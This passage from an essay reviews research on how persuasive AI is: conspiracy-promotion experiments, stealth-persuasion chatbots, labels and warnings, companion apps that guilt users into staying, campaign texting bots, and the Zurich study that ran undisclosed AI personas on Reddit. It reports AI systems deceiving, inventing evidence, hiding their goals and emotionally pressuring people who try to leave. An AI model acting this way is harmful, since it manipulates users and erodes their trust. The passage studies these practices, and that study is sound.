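It is hard to say which models are the most persuasive, because different tests rank them differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models on nine automated tests. In most of these tests, the model tries to persuade another model rather than a person. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The eight reliable tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

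Some models decline manipulative tasks in persuasion tests and score zero, so a low score can reflect unwillingness rather than inability. This would be a problem for any law that let people refuse only "highly persuasive" AI, because a regulator who relied on one test might exempt a system that came first on another.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting people than at misleading them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief before and after on a 0 to 100 scale. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this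 kind had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The standard version, used in the second experiment, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not significant in either experiment. However, very large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

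By this measure, someone equally likely to meet an honest chatbot or a misleading one gains about as much as she loses by refusing both. She would also struggle to pick out the honest one by how they come across. In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more informative and less adversarial.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then reduced belief about as much as before, by 11.0 points, but increased belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as the standard version. Only 6% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, down from 23%.

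Its remaining influence came mostly from true statements that it selected or combined to suggest a false conclusion. Breakey's Anna does something similar when she withholds facts that might count against her position. A rule that chatbots must tell the truth would therefore protect the voter from much of what she has reason to fear, but she might still want to refuse a chatbot that followed the rule.

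Developers can build stronger safeguards into their models. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. How much a listener protects herself by refusing therefore depends on which model the persuader has chosen and what instructions it has, and she usually can't see either.

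Participants who had talked to a misleading chatbot then had a second AI conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction came immediately, which would rarely happen in ordinary life. It also came from another chatbot, so a voter who blocks all AI after being misled will need a person to correct the false claims.

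A quiz experiment allows a more exact comparison of the gains and losses from persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions. Some of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for persuading them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

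| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. If persuaders argue for the right answer half the time, people average about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, so neither improves their scores. Claude's good advice helped more than a person's, but its bad advice hurt more. At these rates, listening to Claude helps only if it argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. This is close to the 57% chance of honesty above which the trusting judge benefits from hearing the prosecutor.

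The figure would be lower for people who adjusted their trust to suit the persuader, as quiz takers did to some extent. Claude started with a lead of about 13 points over human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but the lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. The quiz takers sometimes knew the right answer and could see Claude arguing against it, which happens less often with a disputed policy. The lead may also depend on the model, since DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

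### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When listeners from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but the decline is too large for that to matter much.

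More of the effect remained in studies that followed up sooner. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the election study. The studies used different models and topics, so these figures can't be combined into a single rate of decline, but most of the effect of one conversation seems to disappear within weeks.

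A chat in May will probably have little influence on a vote in November, but one the evening before could have nearly its full effect. A refusal is therefore most valuable shortly before a decision, which is also when a voter would have the most to lose by lifting the refusal on impulse. These studies don't show what happens to someone who talks politics with the same assistant every week. Further conversations might renew the effect before it fades.

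Some results of persuasion don't fade, because the listener has already acted. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to give their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

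The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got more signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies got the most, adding 23.7 points. The large effects on opinion in other experiments may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

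Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A candidate's chatbot is therefore most likely to talk a voter into signing something if she already likes him, though she might see no reason to refuse the chatbot because it can hardly convert her. If she refuses only arguments about the issues, the campaign can still ask her to sign or donate.

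### Everyone had agreed to take part

All of these experiments used volunteers, and the main ones paid them. People who would refuse to talk to a persuasive AI had little reason to sign up, so the experiments probably included few of the people who would use a right to decline.

People who would refuse persuasion by AI might be harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more changed their views more, and people who distrust it are presumably more likely to refuse. But some people refuse because they know they are easily persuaded, as the young Scott Alexander was by books on ancient history, and they might change their views more than average. In the contests between AI and humans, AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but all the participants had chosen to take part.

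Paying participants also secures their attention. People in the *Science* study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, so the conversations must have interested them somewhat. But outside the lab, few people even answer a campaign's texts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that AI's advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab yet.

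The set-up may have favoured AI in other ways. To keep out AI-generated text, Hackenburg and colleagues stopped human persuaders, who also couldn't type while waiting for a reply, from pasting in prepared answers. Both rules would have slowed them down, and speed seems to be a large part of AI's advantage. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so the results don't show that a chatbot would out-persuade a friend or a family doctor. Listeners heard from only one side during the chat, unlike in a real campaign.

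No persuader in these experiments continued after a listener had asked it to stop. Listeners could end the conversation, and an ethics committee would probably not approve a study in which they couldn't. The experiments therefore measure how much AI persuades people who are willing to listen, and can't be used to estimate how much it would persuade someone who had already said no.

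## Experiments on noticing, resisting and leaving

A voter who did not refuse a chatbot in advance may still be able to protect herself once it starts writing to her. She would need to recognise that it is trying to persuade her, resist arguments that don't deserve her trust, and leave when she wants to. If most people can do all three, a right to refuse in advance adds little beyond convenience.

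### Recognising an AI

People often seem to know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted in July 2026 with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw no label, but 98–99% of every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those without a label remembered seeing one.

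That test was easy because every participant talked to an AI, so anyone who always guessed "AI" would have been right. The chatbot's polished, information-heavy replies probably also made it easy to recognize. An AI that imitates a person should be harder to spot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, lists passing as human in extended conversations as one of AI's recent abilities. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which some participants thought they were arguing with another person when an AI had written all the replies.

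People's expectations probably matter a great deal. If a person sends a voter the first campaign text and a chatbot then takes over, the voter may keep assuming that a person is writing.

### Noticing an attempt to persuade

People who know that a chatbot is an AI may still not know what its operators want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether users notice a hidden purpose. They built a chatbot platform, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It took the side they opposed, but only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other participants used an unmodified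 chatbot.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted 21% of people to the chatbot's side on whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, while the hidden arguments shifted about 1%, which could be chance.

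Users noticed the persuasion, but only slightly. On a five-point scale, those who had the persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users. The differences were small partly because the subject never came up for 40% of the group. An openly persuasive chat raised the rating for persuasive intent about twelve times as much. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice even less.

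This is fairly reassuring for a voter who encounters an occasional slanted aside. Velez and colleagues had told their chatbot to be discreet, and an operator who wanted larger effects would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which more users would notice. But that trade-off protects her less when she raises the subject herself. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to favour it or to give a balanced account. Among 2,922 users, those with the favourable version became more positive by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

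A writing assistant has a similar advantage, because its user has already chosen the subject and asked it for text. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model affected people's own views. Someone drafting a letter is presumably thinking about the wording rather than checking the suggestions for a point of view.

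### Persuasion in ordinary answers

Assistants also use persuasive techniques without being asked to. An April 2026 audit by Poungpeth and colleagues examined how often this happens. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions, taking the posts from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. They used these questions in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. The assistant had minimal instructions in half of the conversations and was told to be persuasive in the other half.

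AI models given minimal instructions used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of AI replies and 22.6% of human ones. Framing, or presenting a matter in a particular light, came second at 34.3%. Human replies relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. The models' techniques varied by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% overall.

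These figures don't mean that assistants are constantly trying to change people's minds, because the list of 40 techniques includes logic, evidence and encouragement, which a good explanation or a kind reply would also contain. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a technique's presence doesn't make a message persuasive, and they didn't measure anyone's opinions. The AI replies may also have contained more techniques partly because they were longer. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the techniques, including those in its own replies. The people who checked its labels agreed with each other only moderately on the rarer techniques in AI text.

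The audit is more useful as a warning about how to word a refusal. If the voter told her assistant to use no persuasive techniques at all, and a regulator judged the replies by this list, only three of the 7,657 would have complied. A narrower instruction might work better. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing became much more common, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7% of replies. So an assistant that stops inviting the user to reflect may have started arguing for something, though this is a rough sign at best.

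In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each made 20 predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw its written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. This happened even though the software told them after every choice whether they had been correct. Nobody was trying to mislead the participants, so they had little reason to be on guard.

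### Arguing back

People who notice an argument can answer it, and answering helps them resist because each objection to their view makes them think of another reason for it. Tomaino tested whether people do this less when they argue with an AI. Each participant had a partner who argued against their initial position on a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the partners' replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person.

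Participants who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having one that someone had fixed in advance. Tomaino therefore thinks people see little point in trying to change its mind. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, participants argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when the AI sent a single message that participants couldn't reply to.

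These people would be right about the campaign's chatbot, whose side is fixed. But arguing would still be useful to the voter, mainly because it helps her own thinking.

Other experiments don't find the same effect. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, based on 554 people, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI, not because of it. The experiments may disagree because they covered different subjects. A person can defend evening exercise by thinking of more reasons to like it, but a detailed rebuttal of a factual claim is harder to answer without knowing the facts. If so, believing a persuader is an AI would lower people's resistance mainly on questions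 of taste and value, which include many political ones.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* offers another explanation for why people listen to AI. In the experiments it reports, people were more open to an opposing view when it came from an AI, which they considered better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to tell people that whoever runs the AI does want to persuade them.

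Arguing back has a drawback if the AI responds with more arguments. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Since AI seems to persuade largely through the amount of material it presents, a voter who keeps objecting may strengthen her own view but also prompt the chatbot to send her more material.

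### Labels and warnings

If people lower their guard because they misunderstand what they are dealing with, the simplest remedy to try is a label that identifies the AI, as some laws require. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels on written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some of the 1,601 American participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

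Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments with an AI label as significantly less persuasive than identical ones with a human label. But people can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion, so ratings are a poor substitute for measuring people's opinions before and after they read it.

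Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the effect of labeling a chatbot as AI in live conversation. Support for the policy the chatbot argued for rose by 12.6 points during the chat without a label, and by 13.1 points with a label, shown as a prominent card and a banner. A third group saw the same label and also the chatbot's instructions: which side to argue for, how to argue, and to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and considered the conversation more manipulative, although the chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups.

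The label may have failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Tomaino's results suggest that a label could even backfire for someone who doesn't know. If the voter thinks a volunteer is texting her and then learns from a label that it is software, she may stop arguing and listen.

Information about motives is more useful, and it needn't be specific. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that language models can sound confident, may have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may present only one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing or one of 15 other political topics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling people which side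 the AI would take made no significant difference, and the warning didn't significantly lower their general trust in AI.

In absolute terms, the reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because on several topics the AI didn't move people far to begin with. In both this study and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, participants saw the warning just before the chat and answered questions just after it. People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and their design can't separate the effect of disclosing the AI's goal from the effect of disclosing its order to hide that goal.

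Neither experiment tested whether a warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Listeners are poor at spotting an AI's inaccurate claims, so a warning may make them discount everything it says. The warning would then have about half the effect of a refusal, including about half the harm when the AI is right.

A voter could give herself the general warning, since it isn't specific to one chatbot, but she would have to remember it at the right moment. She can't learn a chatbot's instructions unless its operator reveals them. Campaigns have a reason not to reveal them, because participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported penalizing it more heavily.

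### Saying goodbye

A chatbot can respond when the voter tries to leave, so she might need a law to protect her even though she can always stop answering. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when people say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. In three sets of real chats, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

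The researchers then tested six popular apps, with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion, and said it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, a hook or some other emotional pressure. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing, and none of its replies used such pressure. Two of the researchers classified the replies themselves and agreed almost every time. The test can't show whether the companies intended the replies or how the apps respond to people who have used them for months.

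To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. After that, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
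| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer before they go | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It complains that they are leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It begs them to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity kept people talking when the chatbot hinted at one more thing, while its other replies made some people angry enough to answer. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations where people had written again, and in 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 42.8%, they were polite about it. One participant who had faced repeated pleas reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

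A second experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long attachment.

People stayed only an extra minute or so, and everyone in the experiment had a prominent button for ending the conversation. They were also paid volunteers who had said goodbye because the software told them to. Part of the difference may be ordinary manners, since the friendly farewell closed the conversation, whereas "one more thing" invited a question. But at the rate at which AI made claims in the contests with human persuaders, 98 seconds is enough for about four more claims to someone who has already said she wants to go.

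De Freitas and colleagues call these replies a dark pattern, an interface designed to steer people away from a choice they would otherwise make. Cookie banners use similar tricks. Companies might avoid such replies if they lost users over them, so the researchers showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and asked whether it would make them stop using the app. People were much more likely to say yes when the app begged the user to stay or described grabbing the user's arm. The hint of one more thing, which had kept people longest, made them no more likely to say yes than a neutral reply.

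### Where listeners need outside help

Competition therefore won't reliably protect people who are trying to leave, but a rule could. A user who says goodbye has stated a decision to leave, and the operator can have the chatbot accept it, as Flourish did every time. A regulator could check compliance by sending the chatbot a few hundred goodbyes and reading its replies, without deciding which of its earlier arguments were fair.

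A listener also needs outside help to notice hidden instructions, because she sees only her own conversation and can't compare it with what other people received or what the same chatbot wrote last month. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same questions repeatedly and look for a change in slant. Auditors would find it harder to catch a slant that appears only for certain users.

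People can manage resistance themselves better than the other stages, by remembering that someone may have told the chatbot what to argue and by answering back. But participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6 points towards its side. Someone who expects to be persuaded is safer refusing before the first message than relying on a warning.

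## Who listens when people are free not to

Most people who get a text from a campaign's chatbot never answer it, so in a sense they have already declined. If hardly anyone outside experiments listens to a persuasive AI, a formal right to decline might protect people from something that rarely happens.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Persuasion takes two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller and point out that almost all research on AI persuasion measures only the second step. If only 1% of a campaign's contacts talk to a chatbot, and it persuades 10% of them, it has persuaded one contact in a thousand.

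Simon argues that being persuasive is the "easy" part for an AI and that getting someone's attention is hard. This difficulty applies "for good and ill", so a health service that used a chatbot to help people stop smoking would face it too.

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion too easy, partly because people who volunteer for them probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. Outside experiments, a canvasser has to get a hearing before the householder shuts the door. A more capable AI might write first messages that more people answer, but its skill in argument can't persuade someone who deletes the first message unread.

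### Replies to campaign chatbots

Tadepalli's main example is the midterm campaign whose chatbot had a 1.7% reply rate, a figure he takes from CBS News. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied talked with it for an hour or more. So of every 1,000 voters the campaign targeted, 17 replied and two or three talked for that long.

A larger effort in April had a lower reply rate. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. It texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. In a text quoted by the station, the sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant. Subtext, a texting company, reports a 2% response rate for nearly 71,000 texts from another campaign.

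The highest figure, 5–10%, comes from the vendor Vector Political. But NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* also reports that Vector had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both figures could be right if Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations, since it says 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. It may also have texted the same people several times.

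All these numbers come from campaigns and vendors, who would like them to be high, so they probably are as low as reported. Why people don't reply is less clear. None of the figures comes with a reply rate for human texters, and a person usually sends the first text, so most people who ignore one have turned down a campaign rather than an AI. Some of them will already support the candidate or be busy.

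Ignoring a campaign's texts also doesn't stop more from arriving, whereas a refusal that campaigns had to respect would. Subtext advertises that people read 95% of texts within three minutes, so even those who never reply have usually seen the opening line. One voter in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super" annoying.

### A dollar for a conversation

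Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot if an ad invited them to. They first spent $199.74 on ads on Meta's platforms, which led to 55 conversations where the person wrote at least one message. They then ran ads that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw these, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two.

People scroll past most advertisements without considering them, so the other 99% didn't necessarily refuse to talk politics with an AI. Offering people a dollar also seems to have made a difference, because the ads that offered it produced nearly four times as many conversations per dollar spent on advertising. The two sets of ads weren't identical, but the result suggests that many people who ignore a chatbot don't particularly object to it and just have no reason to bother.

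Chen and colleagues estimated that winning a vote costs $48–74 with a chatbot, depending on how a campaign finds its listeners, and $100 with video ads. Simon cites nearly the same figures as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap. However, the comparison assumes that the chatbot works as well on ordinary voters as on paid volunteers, while the ads work only 1% as well on ordinary voters as on paid volunteers. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the ads would cost only about $7 per vote, much less than the chatbot.

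The researchers meant to be cautious about ads, and they acknowledge that they may have been too generous to the chatbot. When they compared transcripts, people recruited from a paid survey site were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta ads. So even the few people who answer an ad may be harder to persuade than the volunteers in most experiments.

### Elections and influence operations

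If AI persuasion were working on a large scale, it might show up in election results. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, he reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence. Ads that changed minds in September would already have affected the polls in October, and polls can be wrong for many other reasons. Most of the money also went to ads that people watch, while the largest effects in experiments came from conversations. The result makes it unlikely that AI ads caused a huge late swing to the Republicans, but few people expected one.

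Influence operations are covert attempts to sway the public, often through fake accounts. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report described five. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

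These operations used the models of 2024, and the report could include only those that OpenAI had found, so it would miss any that reached a large audience unnoticed. Tadepalli also mentions that a watchdog called the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured it.

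The attention argument holds up well for messages from strangers. People ignore nearly all of them, and there is little evidence that the rest have changed an election. A right to refuse such messages would mostly save people annoyance, much as a "no canvassers" sign does.

### When the listener starts the conversation

The argument is much less reassuring about an assistant that people consult every day, because they have already given it their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who couldn't decide whom to support for mayor but wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. She asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor.

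This was advice in that she asked for it and it served a goal she already had. But it also recommended one candidate over another, and no campaign had to pay for an advertisement or wait for a reply. If a developer had biased the answer, ignoring strangers' texts would not have protected her.

NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. That is more than 20 times the number of conversations Vector had in about half a year. The estimate comes from an AI-marketing company working for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, and both benefit if campaigns take chatbots seriously. Even if every question came from a different American adult, only about one adult in 400 would ask one each week.

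Assistants can influence people even when they aren't part of a campaign. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models and found that the models had substantial influence. They judged this influence against how opinions had changed in four earlier Deliberative Polls, events where members of the public discuss an issue before giving their views, rather than assuming it was bad. By that standard, an assistant that moves people the way a good discussion would benefits them, and someone who refused its influence would lose that benefit.

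A small influence on many people can also matter more than a large influence on a few. If the 10,000 people who answered the Wisconsin chatbot shifted by five percentage points, the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assume, that would be about 500 votes. If 15% of the same 1.1 million voters consulted an assistant that shifted them by only one point, that would be about 1,650 votes. Taylor won easily, so neither shift would have changed the result, but 1,650 votes could decide a close race.

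The calculation assumes the assistant leans the same way with everybody. Assistants from rival companies might lean in different directions and partly cancel each other out. The hidden arguments Velez and colleagues tested also had very little effect. Still, the voter can't escape this influence by staying silent. She would have to give up an assistant she uses for recipes and work emails, or find some way to refuse only the influence.

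### An AI on a forum that had banned it

People also can't decline an AI's persuasion by ignoring it if they don't know it is there. Over roughly four months in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written comments, without users' knowledge, on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose debates Freeborn and colleagues studied. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Posters give a delta to a reply that has changed or seriously challenged their view.

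The preliminary write-up *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) cites expert warnings about malicious actors using AI to produce deceptive content on an unprecedented scale. The researchers' own accounts were also deceptive. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

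The AI comments that drew on personal information about the poster were the most persuasive, although tailoring made little difference in the larger experiments. A delta is a weaker measure than those experiments used, because it is a public courtesy from someone who came to the forum to hear opposing views. Nobody checked whether the people who gave deltas still held their new views a month later.

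The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so the whole community had in effect refused them in advance. The researchers could claim that people on the forum wanted persuasion, since they had asked for arguments, but the researchers admitted breaking the rule. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Without that disclosure, a poster could ignore a particular comment but couldn't refuse it on the grounds that an AI had written it.

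Reddit didn't reliably catch the accounts either. It had removed 21 of the 34 that the researchers eventually disclosed, according to the University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*.

Hiding the AI may not have made its arguments more persuasive. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot told some participants it was human and others it was an AI, and it persuaded both groups equally well. But hiding the AI gave the Zurich researchers access to people who had decided to keep AI out. A campaign that expects people to refuse its chatbot has the same reason to hide its use of AI.

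The moderators learned of the experiment and spent more than a month discussing it with the researchers, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. They told the forum's users in April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Such a loss of trust would also harm users who had never encountered one of the accounts.

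The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed.

The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", recommended changes, and advised them to follow the forum's rules. But a spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions aren't legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews in future. It would not block publication, saying that the study "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal.

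The researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. These responses may deter other researchers, but they came after the experiment was over, so the people who had argued with the bots had no chance to refuse.

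### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that many people are wary of political information from AI. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes polling in which about a third of voters trusted information from candidates more than information from AI, and another third trusted neither. So at most a third trusted AI and trusted it at least as much as the candidates.

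In the same polling, 15% of voters said they planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but 62% planned to use Google search, which now puts AI summaries above its results. Many people who don't plan to ask an AI about politics will therefore read AI-written answers anyway. They may not think of this as using AI, so a survey that asked only about chatbots would miss it.

Similarly, people can evidently say that they distrust a source labelled as AI and still let it change their minds. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study for a foundation linked to American political consultants, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with disclaimers, but an AI label did not make Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot any less persuasive. People may respond differently to videos and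 chats.

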